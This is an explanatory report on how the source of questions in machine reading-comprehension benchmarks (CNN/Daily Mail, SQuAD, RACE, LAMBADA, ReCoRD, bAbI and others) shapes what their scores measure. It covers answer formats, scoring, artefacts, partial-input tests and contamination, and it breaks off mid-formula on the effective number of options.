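# How the source of benchmark questions shapes what reading-comprehension benchmarks measure

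## What is a reading-comprehension benchmark, and what does the source of its questions decide?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a standard test of how well a computer system understands written text. The system receives a passage and a question about it and returns an answer, and a program compares that answer with one that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. The idea is an old one in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces it back to 1977 and a program called QUALM, which answered questions about stories.

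For decades the tests were small. A 1999 reading system had 60 stories for development and 60 for testing, and MCTest, a 2013 set of short stories, had 2,000 questions. Later neural networks needed far more examples to train on. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) used a program to turn the summary points on two news sites into more than a million questions, the collection now called CNN/Daily Mail. SQuAD (2016) took its questions from paid online workers, MS MARCO (2016) from the logs of a search engine, and RACE (2017) from school exams. More recently, developers have used language models to write the questions, as in *MultiWikiQA* (2025), which covers Wikipedia articles in 306 languages.

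By 2020 the best systems had passed the human score on SQuAD and several other benchmarks, yet Zeng and colleagues still saw a "giant gap" between those systems and human readers. Both can be true because a score measures performance only on the questions in the test, and the source of those questions does much to determine what kind of reading they require.

### Passage, question and answer

Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, surveyed 60 English datasets and defined the type by three components, namely a passage, a question and an answer. Zeng and colleagues write this as a = f(p, q), where the system must learn the function f that maps a passage p and a question q to the answer a. They add that most native speakers should agree that the question is about the passage and that the answer is correct and contains nothing irrelevant.

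Benchmark answers come in several formats. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, illustrate nearly all of them with one short text, "Einstein was born in 1879". A cloze question removes a word or name from a sentence, such as the year here, and the reader must restore it. If the question is "When was Einstein born?" and the system must mark the answer in the text, 1879 is a span answer, a continuous stretch of words copied from the passage. A multiple-choice version of the same question could offer 1879 and 1880, with 1880 as the distractor, or wrong option. In the free-text format, the system writes its own answer. Some benchmarks also have yes/no questions, and some include unanswerable questions, such as "Where did Einstein go to school?", for which the right response is that the text does not give the answer.

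Each format has a drawback. Span answers are easy to collect, since a person only has to write the question and select the answer, and they are fairly easy to check. But as Rogers and colleagues point out, the format makes it hard to ask about an author's intentions or about anything the text implies but does not state. Multiple choice lifts that restriction because the options can use any words, but if the wrong options are easy to rule out, the question does not separate good readers from bad ones. Free text permits any question, but each question has many acceptable answers.

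Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argue in *Know What You Don't Know* that when every question has its answer in the passage, a system can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking whether the text supports it. They therefore paid workers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions that SQuAD's paragraphs seem to answer, and released the enlarged dataset as SQuAD 2.0.

### Scoring

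The usual score for cloze and multiple-choice questions is accuracy, the share of questions the system gets right. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

Span answers need something more forgiving, because two people can mark slightly different stretches of text and both be right. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, used two measures, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. Token F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partial overlap, where a token is roughly a word. Suppose the reference answer is "property damage" and the system returns "severe property damage":

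- Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference: 2 of 3, or 2/3.
- Recall is the share of the reference's words that the system returned: 2 of 2, or 1.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 2/3 × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

This answer would score zero on exact match. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses the highest F1 against any of them, and the benchmark's overall score is the average over all questions.

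People do not reach 100% on these measures either. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of others and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on SQuAD's test questions. Most mismatches came from optional words. For example, "monsoon trough" scored against "movement of the monsoon trough" gets an F1 of two thirds. F1 also does not account for meaning, so "no property damage" would score the same 0.8 as "severe property damage".

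On an unanswerable question, a system scores 1 if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer. The mix of questions therefore matters when interpreting a score. In the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions have no answer, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100.

Free-text answers are the hardest to score. MS MARCO uses ROUGE and BLEU, which come from research on summarisation and translation and count the word sequences a generated text shares with human-written ones. For the MS MARCO question "tablespoon in cup", one editor answered "16" and another rewrote this as "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." Both are correct, but the token F1 between them is only 0.29. Even so, comparison with a fixed answer is still the norm. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found exact matching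 in 81.3% of them.

### What "source" covers

The "source" of a benchmark covers at least five choices: who asked the questions, whether the askers had read the passage, why they asked, who wrote the answers, and who chose the documents. This report uses "question source" for the origin of the questions and "document source" for the origin of the texts. *DuReader* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which describes a Chinese benchmark built from the logs of the search engine Baidu, already listed the two in separate columns when comparing datasets.

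DuReader split 200,000 user questions at random into two halves. It fetched documents for one half from Baidu's web search and for the other from Baidu Zhidao, a site where members of the public answer each other's questions. Annotators found no answer for 1.5% of the questions in the web half and 9.7% in the Zhidao half. The questions in both halves came from the same source, so the difference comes from the documents.

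Benchmarks can use the same kind of question writer but differ in whether the writer sees the passage. Paid workers wrote the questions for both SQuAD and NewsQA, a benchmark on CNN articles. SQuAD's workers could see the paragraph, while NewsQA's workers saw only the headline and summary points. According to Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 9.5% of NewsQA's questions had no answer in the article.

The table sets out the four main benchmarks. The RACE figures come from Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), and the MS MARCO figures come from Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), who later updated their paper to describe the enlarged 2018 version.

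| Benchmark | Question source | Document source | Answer format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | A program that deletes a name from a news site's summary point | CNN and Daily Mail articles | One name, in coded form | About 1.4 million questions on 312,000 articles |
| RACE | Teachers in China writing English exams for pupils aged 12 to 18 | The exam papers | Multiple choice, four options | 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages |
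| SQuAD | Paid online workers reading the paragraph | Wikipedia | Span | 107,785 questions on 536 articles |
| MS MARCO | Users of the search engine Bing | Web pages that Bing retrieved | Free text by paid editors, or no answer | 1,010,916 questions with 8.8 million passages |

Research papers use these labels more loosely. Bajaj and colleagues include a comparison table whose "Question Source" column marks both RACE and DuReader as crowd-sourced, meaning written by paid online workers. Both labels are wrong, since RACE's questions come from teachers and DuReader's come from search users. Paid workers did write DuReader's answers, which may explain its label. The text just below the table describes both datasets correctly.

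Other papers misreport other details. Lai and colleagues group MS MARCO with the span benchmarks although its editors write the answers, and *MORABLES* (2025), a paper on moral reasoning about fables, repeats the error eight years later. He and colleagues give RACE 870,000 questions, nearly nine times the real number, possibly because of a misplaced digit, since its training portion has 87,866. Readers who want to know where a benchmark's questions came from should check its makers' original account of how they collected them.

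### Asking to know and asking to test

Rogers and colleagues regard the asker's purpose as the most fundamental of the five choices. People ask information-seeking questions to learn the answer, and probing questions to test a reader on an answer they already know. Search queries and forum posts are mostly information-seeking, while exam questions and the questions SQuAD's workers wrote are probing.

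A question's purpose tends to affect its other properties. People who want to know something usually have no particular text in mind, and they almost never supply four answer options. Their questions are often vague or rest on a false assumption. They also tend to be simpler than the hardest probing questions, because people don't ask a search engine complicated questions they don't expect it to handle. A probing question is usually written about one specific passage. Its writer can target a particular skill, but may produce a question that nobody would really ask, because a person who had the paragraph would just read it.

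Rogers and colleagues are wary of preferring information-seeking questions as the more natural kind, because what people type into Google is in no way representative of everything they ask in a day. Information-seeking and probing questions differ in the circumstances of asking, so they can't always be told apart by wording alone. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" is a SQuAD question, but a college applicant could have typed it. Pairing a user's question with a single document that probably contains the answer also turns it into something close to a probing question.

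### One passage, five questions

An invented passage makes the differences easier to see:

> Harnwick closed its old iron footbridge in March after divers found cracks in two of the piers. The engineer Ruth Dale had warned the council about the bridge four years earlier, but councillors put off repairs to pay for a new library. Until a replacement opens next summer, a free ferry will carry walkers across the river every twenty minutes.

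A program that deletes words would turn a summary of the story into a question like "____ raised the alarm about the bridge long before it closed." The answer is Ruth Dale. An editor wrote the original sentence to sum up the news, not to ask a question.

An exam writer might ask "What can we learn about the council?" and offer four options: (A) it did not know the bridge was in poor condition; (B) it put a library ahead of the bridge; (C) it sent divers to repair the piers; (D) it will charge walkers for the ferry. The answer is B, although no sentence in the passage states this in those words. Each wrong option uses something from the passage.

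A paid worker who can see the passage and has a few minutes to write several questions might type "How often does the ferry cross the river?" and highlight "every twenty minutes" as the answer. This question has high lexical overlap with the passage, meaning that many of its words, such as "ferry" and "river", also appear near the answer.

A search user who has never seen the passage types "harnwick bridge reopening". The query is not a full sentence, and it assumes that the old bridge will reopen. A good answer has to correct that assumption by explaining that the bridge is closed and a replacement should open next summer. No part of the passage can be copied as the answer.

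A forum post would be longer, such as "We're moving to Harnwick in the autumn and my daughter's school is across the river. Is the ferry reliable in bad weather, or should we plan on driving round?" The passage helps with part of this but doesn't mention the weather. A useful reply would need local experience and some judgement.

### What a score is evidence of

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the same thing as the ability in the benchmark's name. Whether this is justified depends on the benchmark's construct validity, a term from psychological testing. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. A spelling test has high validity as a measure of spelling but low validity as a measure of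 intelligence, however carefully the examiner marks it.

The first difficulty in benchmarking reading comprehension is defining it. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, borrow a three-level account from psychology. A reader takes in the words and grammar of each sentence, links the sentences to one another, and builds a coherent picture of the situation that also draws on background knowledge. The ferry question requires little beyond understanding a single sentence. The exam question requires linking the warning, the delay and the library, and some idea of how councils spend money. Sugawara and colleagues judged that most benchmarks of the time did not test the third level well.

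A second difficulty is that a correct answer does not show how the system found it. An artefact is a regularity, left by the way a dataset was made, that lets a system answer without the intended skill. In the Harnwick passage only one phrase states a frequency, so a system that has learned to answer "how often" questions by finding "every" and a number will get the ferry question right without working out what crosses what. Similarly, if exam writers tend to make the correct option longer than the distractors, a system could choose the longest option without reading the passage. Researchers look for artefacts with partial-input tests, in which they remove the passage or the question and see how much a system can still answer.

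When Hermann and colleagues built CNN/Daily Mail, they tried to block one such shortcut, answering from prior knowledge of famous people, by replacing the names in every article with coded markers. They concluded that performance on their data "truly measures reading comprehension capability". Coded names don't support that conclusion on their own, because they force a system to use the article, but it could still answer by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and taking a name from it.

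Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. In 42.6% of the benchmarks, some of the questions or tasks came from earlier benchmarks, so an artefact of the original question source can pass into later tests whose makers did not choose that source.

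## What does a question made by deleting a word from a text test?

According to *SCDE* (Kong, Gangal and Hovy, 2020), Wilson Taylor proposed the cloze test, in which readers fill in missing words, in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is, and it later became a common exercise in public exams. Cloze questions appeal to benchmark makers because the text supplies both the question and the answer, so nobody has to write either one. The skill such a question tests depends on which sentence is chosen, which word is deleted from it, and whether anyone checks that a reader could restore the word.

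### How Hermann and colleagues built CNN/Daily Mail

Hermann and colleagues started from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles. The bullet points that sum up each story mostly reword the article instead of copying it. A program then did the following:

1. It found the named entities in the article and the bullet points, such as people, places and organisations, and grouped the different expressions that refer to the same one, such as "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson". This grouping is called coreference resolution.
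2. It removed one entity from one bullet point and left a gap. A bullet point with three entities could produce three questions.
3. It replaced every entity in the article and the question with a code such as "ent212", and shuffled the codes each time a system loaded the example.
4. It dropped articles of more than 2,000 tokens and questions whose answer did not appear in the article.

One article reports that a BBC producer, Oisin Tymon, will not press charges against the presenter Jeremy Clarkson for allegedly hitting him. The question replaces Tymon's name with X: "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." After codes replace the names, Clarkson is ent212 and the correct answer, Tymon, is ent193.

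Hermann and colleagues replaced names with codes because of questions like "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A simple language model, a program that predicts words from the words around them, would fill in "cancer" without using the article, because the Daily Mail writes about beating cancer so often. The codes are shuffled, so ent37 may be a city in one example and a footballer in the next. *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (Wang, Onishi and colleagues, 2016) describes the codes as pointers with no meaning of their own.

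The codes do not hide how often an entity appears or which words surround it. A CNN article in the dataset mentions about 26 entities on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The most frequent entity is the answer to 30.5% of the CNN validation questions, and one of the three most frequent is the answer to 58.1%. This is probably because a story's main character appears often in the article and again in the summary.

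A simple word-matching program that Hermann and colleagues tried did better still. It lined up the gap with each mention of each entity in the article and measured how close the question's other words were to the same words in the article. For example, one question was "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article said that Hanks "is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The program scored 50.9% on the CNN test questions and 55.5% on the Daily Mail ones. The researchers' best neural networks scored 63.8% and 69.0%, only about 13 points higher.

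### What Chen, Bolton and Manning found

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built two systems and examined 100 questions by hand to learn how much understanding the questions required.

The simpler system was a classifier that ranked the entities in an article using eight kinds of feature. Removing one kind at a time and measuring accuracy again on the CNN development questions showed how much each contributed. With all eight, the classifier scored 67.1%.

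| Feature of each candidate entity | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| The one or two words beside it match those beside the gap | 60.5% |
| How often it appears in the article | 63.7% |
| How close the question's words are to it | 65.4% |
| It has the same grammatical link to a word as the gap has | 65.6% |
| Where it first appears in the article | 65.9% |
| It shares a sentence with another entity or verb from the question | 66.0% |
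| Whether it appears in the question | 67.0% |
| Whether it appears in the article | 67.1% |

The last feature makes no difference because every candidate appears in the article. Matching the neighbouring words matters most, followed by frequency. A program can compute all eight features without representing what the story is about, yet the classifier scored 67.9% on the CNN test questions, higher than every system in the paper by Hermann and colleagues.

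The second system was a neural network adapted from one of theirs. It converts each word of the article into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, and converts the whole question into a single list. It then gives more weight to the article words that best match the question and picks the entity that fits the weighted result. It scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on Daily Mail, and combining five copies raised the scores to 77.6% and 79.2%.

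Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the CNN development set and sorted them by hand according to what a reader would need to do to answer them.

| Category | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the words around the gap also surround the answer in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase: one sentence in the article rewords the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
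| Partial clue: no full match, but some shared words or ideas | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error in the data | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for a person | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 74 |

The last two categories contain 25 questions that a careful reader could not answer with confidence, so a system that got everything else right would score 75%, plus a few lucky guesses. The neural reader already answered 70 of the other 75 correctly.

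Hermann and colleagues had themselves published examples of both faults. In one, the program failed to link "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge" and gave her two codes, only one of which counted as correct. In another, the question says that a car bomb went off near a police vehicle "in X". Hiding the names blocked one shortcut, but it also made this question unanswerable, because a reader cannot tell whether X should be the city or the province.

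Of the 75 answerable questions, 73 needed only one sentence of the article, although Hermann and colleagues had written that most of their questions required several. A system mostly had to find the sentence that reworded the summary point and recognise the paraphrase. The seven paraphrase questions that the neural reader got right and the classifier missed show that this takes more than counting words, but it is a much narrower skill than following a news story.

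The ceiling is an estimate based on 100 sampled questions and the judgement of the people who sorted them. With a sample of that size, the true share of unanswerable questions could plausibly be anywhere between about 17% and 34%. The combined reader's score of 77.6% on CNN also suggests that the limit was slightly above 75%.

### Other ways to choose the gap

Several other groups generated questions automatically in the same period, and most tried to fix one of these faults. The table compares their designs. It includes bAbI, whose questions have no gap, because a program generates them too.

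| Benchmark | Where the question comes from | Possible answers | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (2015) | The last of 21 consecutive sentences in a children's book, minus one word | Ten words, taken from the same excerpt | None |
| Who-did-What (2016) | The first sentence of a second news article on the same events, minus a person | Two to five people named in the passage | A program removed questions that simple rules could answer |
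| LAMBADA (2016) | The last sentence of an excerpt from a novel, minus its final word | Any word | Language models, then people |
| ReCoRD (2018) | A later sentence from the same news article, minus an entity | Entities marked in the passage | A neural reader, then people |
| bAbI (2015) | A simulated world of people, places and objects | Usually one word | None needed |

Filling in a deleted word can require the reader to remember earlier events, as in this example from the Children's Book Test. Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper opposed hiring her and will make trouble. Cropper then drives her home and is charming. The final sentence is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little." Both men's names are among the options, so the reader has to remember who gave the warning.

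Other gaps in the same test depend much less on the earlier text. Hill, Bordes and colleagues built the test by deleting four types of word, and in *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015) they asked 15 native English speakers to fill the gaps with and without the preceding 20 sentences. Reading those sentences raised accuracy from 52% to 82% on names, but only from 68% to 71% on prepositions. A language model of the time that saw only the sentence with the gap scored 41% on names. On prepositions it scored 80%, better than people who had the whole excerpt. *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering* (2018) left out the verb and preposition questions because simple language models already matched people on them.

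Even the name and noun questions have a weakness, because a story can continue in more than one way. Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Who did What* that the Children's Book Test measures story completion rather than reading comprehension.

Onishi and colleagues' own benchmark, Who-did-What, takes each question from one newswire article and the passage from another published within two weeks of it. Two journalists are less likely than one to repeat the same wording, and the search program also rejected passages with sentences too similar to the question. In one question, President Eduardo Frei of Chile "will pass the mandate to" someone, and in the passage Ricardo Lagos is the president-elect, so the reader has to connect the two. Onishi and colleagues also removed 49.9% of the questions so that simple rules would do no better than chance. This cut the accuracy of choosing the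 person named most often from 61% to 33%. In 2016, the network of Chen and colleagues scored 64% on Who-did-What, against 73% on CNN. People scored 84% on a sample of 100 questions, and Onishi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to faulty name recognition and parsing.

LAMBADA has the strictest filter. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) started with excerpts from unpublished novels and discarded any whose last word was fairly easy for at least one of four language models to predict. Two people in turn then had to guess the word exactly from the whole excerpt. Up to ten more people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and the excerpt stayed in only if all of them failed. About one in 25 excerpts passed, which left 10,022. In one of them, Julia tells a man that he only has to click the shutter, and the word to guess is "camera",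 which he takes in the last sentence.

This procedure ensures that the answer depends on the earlier sentences and that a reader can work it out from them. No language model that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 scored above 1%, though one guessed the last word of 21.9% of unfiltered excerpts from the same novels. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that the way they chose the items meant standard language models were "bound to fail". The low scores therefore reflect the filter as well as the models, which were tiny compared with those of 2026. The filter also changed the mix of questions. In more than 80% of the items, the missing word already appears earlier in the excerpt, and 48% of the missing words are names, so much of LAMBADA tests whether a reader can keep track of who is present.

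ReCoRD (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct comparison with CNN/Daily Mail because it uses articles from the same two sites. Each passage consists of an article's opening paragraphs and bullet points, and the question is made from a later sentence that shares no three-word sequence with the passage. In one example, the passage reports a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from the song "Taurus". The question says that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost identical to parts of X. The passage does not say this, but a reader can infer it.

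Their program produced 770,000 questions. They removed the 68% that a neural reader could answer, then kept only those that paid workers got right, which left about 120,000. In a sample of 100, they judged that 75 needed common sense and only 3 were paraphrases. Chen and colleagues had classed 54 of their 100 CNN questions as exact matches or paraphrases. The document source is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of sentence and the filtering.

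In 2018, people had a token F1 score of 91.69 out of 100 on ReCoRD, and the best system scored 46.65. Part of this gap was by design, because Zhang and colleagues had selected questions that a machine got wrong and people got right.

bAbI avoids noise by giving up natural text. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, simulated a small world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The program turns the events into sentences and asks about the result. In one example, John picks up a football while he is in the playground, Bob goes off to the kitchen, and the system has to work out where the football is. The program knows the answer because it knows the state of the world.

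Each of bAbI's 20 tasks isolates one skill, such as counting, negation or finding a route, so a failure is easy to interpret. But the vocabulary is only about 150 words, and the sentences follow a few patterns. Wang and colleagues note that hand-written algorithms can answer the questions perfectly. A high score shows that a system can combine a few simple facts in the form bAbI presents them, which is much easier than reading a newspaper.

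### Gaps that teachers choose

A program that deletes words doesn't choose each gap to test a particular skill. In the Harnwick passage, deleting "of" from "two of the piers" would test English usage. Deleting "library" from "a new library" would leave a gap that "school" or "road" could fill just as well. An exam writer can avoid both problems by choosing which word to delete and writing wrong options that fit the sentence but not the story.

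*Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2017) presents CLOTH, a dataset of 99,433 such questions collected from English exams in China. In one story, a secretary finds a bunch of something fresh on her desk. The options include grapes, bananas and flowers, all of which come in bunches and can be fresh. Only later sentences show that the answer is flowers.

To compare the two methods, Xie and colleagues replaced the teachers' gaps with gaps at random positions, and the teachers' options with random words. A small neural network scored 81.5% when trained and tested on the random version, and 48.4% when trained and tested on the teachers' version. People scored 85.9% on the teachers' questions. This shows that automatic questions are easier for a machine, but the experiment changed the gaps and the options together, so it cannot show which change mattered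 more.

SCDE is a dataset of exam passages with whole sentences removed, typically five per passage. The reader fills the gaps from a shared list of about seven sentences. In one experiment, Kong and colleagues changed only the options, replacing the teachers' distractors with random sentences from other passages. The accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, rose from 71.7% to 77.9%. With no distractors, it was 80.9%. People scored 87.1% with the original distractors.

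Even when a teacher chooses which word to delete, the question may test little comprehension of the whole text. Xie and colleagues had workers label 3,000 CLOTH questions, and about 77% tested grammar or needed only the sentence with the gap. People who saw only that sentence chose the right option 71.3% of the time, compared with 85.9% for people who saw the whole passage. A language model trained on a billion words scored 69.5% with only that sentence and hardly improved when it saw three sentences. The teachers were testing pupils' command of English, which includes more than comprehension of the passage. SCDE leaves fewer clues next to the gap, and Kong and colleagues judged that about 42% of its gaps required inference and another 20% required summarizing several sentences.

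### Is the method worth its cost?

The main argument for automatic deletion is scale. Hermann and colleagues got more than a million training questions from existing text, whereas Xie and colleagues got fewer than 100,000 from exam websites, and half of the passages they found were duplicates. The method also works in subjects where question writers would be scarce and expensive. *CliCR* (Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) produced about 100,000 questions from nearly 12,000 medical case reports by deleting medical terms from the "learning points" at the end of each one.

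Another argument for making questions by deleting words is that it avoids the habits of question writers. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the bias that arises when people make up examples on request. Šuster and Daelemans add that people tend to write "wh-" questions, such as who and when questions, while sentences written for another purpose may vary more.

However, nobody asked these questions, so they are neither information-seeking nor deliberately probing. The range of answers is also narrow. In CNN/Daily Mail and ReCoRD the answer is always an entity, and in Who-did-What it is always a person. A system may have to understand a cause or motive to find the right name, as in the Led Zeppelin example, but it never has to state that cause or motive.

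Noise is the most serious problem with these questions because it lowers the score that even an expert can reach. It also appears when the method is used in other subjects. Šuster and Daelemans found about 16% of the medical questions they sampled unanswerable. A reader with medical training got a token F1 of only 0.537, partly because of such questions and partly because many had more than one reasonable answer. Without a human score for comparison, a system scoring 0.5 would look poor even though it was close to expert level.

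People can remove most of the noise by checking the questions, but then the questions are no longer nearly free. LAMBADA cost $1.24 for each question kept after checking. At that price, checking a dataset as large as CNN/Daily Mail would cost about $1.7 million. LAMBADA and ReCoRD support stronger claims about reading than CNN/Daily Mail does, but they are much smaller.

### Later use

Researchers have used these datasets for longer than the systems they first tested on them. Zeng and colleagues report that ReCoRD has been part of SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, since July 2019. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) uses all 20 bAbI tasks along with newly generated examples. bAbI's small vocabulary is an advantage there because a question's difficulty depends largely on the number of statements before it, which researchers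 can control.

The articles and books behind datasets made from published text have been available for years. A current language model may have been trained on them, so a high score needs to be checked for contamination. bAbI's generator can avoid this problem by producing new stories. Zhang and colleagues were already worried about it in 2018. They collected 22,000 new articles for the ReCoRD development and test sets because anyone could download the old ones, but about 30% of the questions in those sets still came from the old articles.

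## What does an exam or quiz question test when a machine answers it?

The exams that supplied CLOTH and SCDE also contain ordinary comprehension questions, which teachers wrote to find out how well pupils read. Each comes with a passage, four options and an answer key, so a benchmark maker can use it as it is. These questions show how well a machine reads only if the teachers' assumptions about pupils also hold for the machine. Quiz questions instead test what people remember, and their writers had no passage in mind.

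### From exam websites to RACE

Lai and colleagues collected RACE from three large, free websites in China that publish English exams. The raw collection had 137,918 passages and 519,878 questions. Cleaning cut the questions to 97,687, fewer than one in five. It removed:

- questions in any other format, such as those without exactly four options
- passages and questions with images or tables
- questions containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph", because the plain text had lost the underlining and the paragraph breaks
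- duplicate passages
- answers that two character-recognition programs read differently, on a website that stored its answer keys as images

Most of these steps only tidy the data, but removing questions that contain "underlined" or "paragraph" changes what the benchmark tests. Exam writers use those words to ask what a word means in context or how a text fits together, so RACE has few such questions. In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) audited the test questions from high-school exams and found that 3,424 of the 3,498 were about the passage's content.

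About 71% of RACE's questions come from high-school exams, for pupils aged 15 to 18, and the rest from middle-school exams, for pupils aged 12 to 15. The high-school passages are longer, averaging 353 words compared with 231 for the middle-school passages.

### What exam writers add

The options in RACE can use any words, so a wrong option can be closer to the wording of the passage than the right one. One passage is set in England before postage stamps, when recipients had to pay for their letters. Alice Brown hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him she doesn't have enough money. After a gentleman pays for her, she admits that she didn't need the letter, because her fiancé had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. One question asks why she handed the letter back. The correct option is that she already knew what was in it, but a program that looks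 for matching words would choose "she had no money to pay the postage", which is almost what she told the mailman.

Because the options are free text, teachers can also ask about the passage as a whole. In one example, the reader must choose the best title for a list of tips on eating during the holidays. "How to avoid holiday feasting" is wrong because the passage encourages people to enjoy the food, and "Do's and don'ts for keeping slim and fit" leaves out the holidays. The best title is "How to avoid weight gain over holidays", although no single sentence of the passage proves it.

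Other questions ask about an author's attitude. In a passage about noise, many people "optimistically thought" that industry awards would lead to quieter appliances, and the reader must decide whether the author is suspicious, positive, enthusiastic or indifferent. The main clue is the adverb "optimistically", which suggests the author does not share the optimism. Lai and colleagues believed no earlier large dataset had included summary or attitude questions.

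The audit by Zyrianova and colleagues supports the claim that RACE requires inference. Of the 1,181 questions they graded for difficulty, fewer than 100 required only matching the same words or synonyms. Accordingly, the systems of 2017 struggled with RACE. The neural network that Chen and colleagues had built for CNN/Daily Mail scored 43.3% on RACE, compared with 73.6% on CNN. The best system scored 44.1% on RACE, and random guessing scored 24.9%.

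Lai and colleagues compared these scores with a "ceiling human performance" of 94.5%. This is the share of sampled questions that they judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, not a score that any group of people achieved. The paid workers who took the test scored 73.3% overall, with 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school ones. Some of them may not have read carefully, so a careful adult would probably score between 73.3% and 94.5%.

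### What an exam assumes about the person taking it

Examiners use questions to distinguish between candidates. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which sets English exams for non-native speakers, tries out new questions on native speakers and on students at the intended level. It calculates each question's facility, the share of candidates who answer correctly, and its discrimination, a measure of how much more often strong candidates answer correctly than weak ones. A question that everyone answers correctly has a facility of 100% and no discrimination, so it is of little use.

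Exam writers have no reason to test abilities that all candidates share, such as knowing that people sometimes lie to avoid embarrassment. A 16-year-old in China can already follow a story in Chinese, and the exam measures how well they can do it in English. Lai and colleagues note that the vocabulary and sentences in RACE are simpler than those in news or Wikipedia articles because the readers are learning the language. A system trained on huge amounts of English has little trouble with the language difficulties that separate the pupils, and the exam may not test what is hard for the system.

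The exam also relies on candidates not having practised on tens of thousands of similar questions. A system trained on RACE has done so, and can pick up habits of exam writers that no pupil would notice. It may also know much more about the world than a pupil. Knowledge is a legitimate part of reading, since nobody could understand the story about Alice without knowing what a letter is, but it becomes a problem when it lets a candidate answer without reading the passage.

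### Taking the passage away

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, measured how often that happens. They trained one version of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, with the passages and another without them. Their main dataset was RACE++, which adds questions from college exams to RACE. They ran the same comparison on two other multiple-choice datasets: COSMOSQA, which tests common sense about everyday situations, and ReClor, which tests graduate-level logical reasoning.

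The table shows the accuracy of systems trained and tested on the same dataset with different parts of the input. All questions have four options.

| What the system saw | RACE++ | COSMOSQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Options only | 41.8% | 57.4% | 49.0% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| Passage and options | 68.2% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
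| Passage, question and options | 85.0% | 84.5% | 69.8% |

Without the passage, the system answered 57.3% of the RACE++ questions correctly. A candidate who knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would get about the same score. With the passage, the system scored about 28 percentage points higher.

The system could have done this by using knowledge of the world or by recognising the habits of the question writers. On ReClor, seeing the question as well as the options added less than 3 points, so nearly all of the success came from the wording of the options. The skill did not transfer to RACE++, where a system trained on ReClor's options alone scored 26.1%, close to chance. The success on ReClor therefore seems to come from how writers phrase right and wrong answers to logic problems.

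On RACE++, giving a system the question as well as the options raised its score by almost 16 points. A system trained on RACE++ questions and options, without passages, scored 54.0% on COSMOSQA, a dataset with different writers and texts. With only the options, it scored 21.4%. So learning the habits of RACE's writers did not help on COSMOSQA, but learning which answers plausibly fit a question did. Liusie and colleagues call this world knowledge and conclude that it is a real skill, though unrelated to comprehension of the passage.

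Some of the questions require little reading. One asks what Google is mainly used for, and the options include "Searching for information" and "Commanding the gateway". Another asks what children with low self-control are more likely to do, and only one of the four options is bad for them. In other questions, general knowledge only narrows the choice. If the question asks for the name of Mina's sister, a candidate can rule out "David" but still has to choose between Sue, Emma and Jenny.

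### The effective number of options

To find such questions automatically, Liusie and colleagues calculate how many options a system without the passage is really choosing between. The system gives each option y a probability P(y), and the effective number of options is

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

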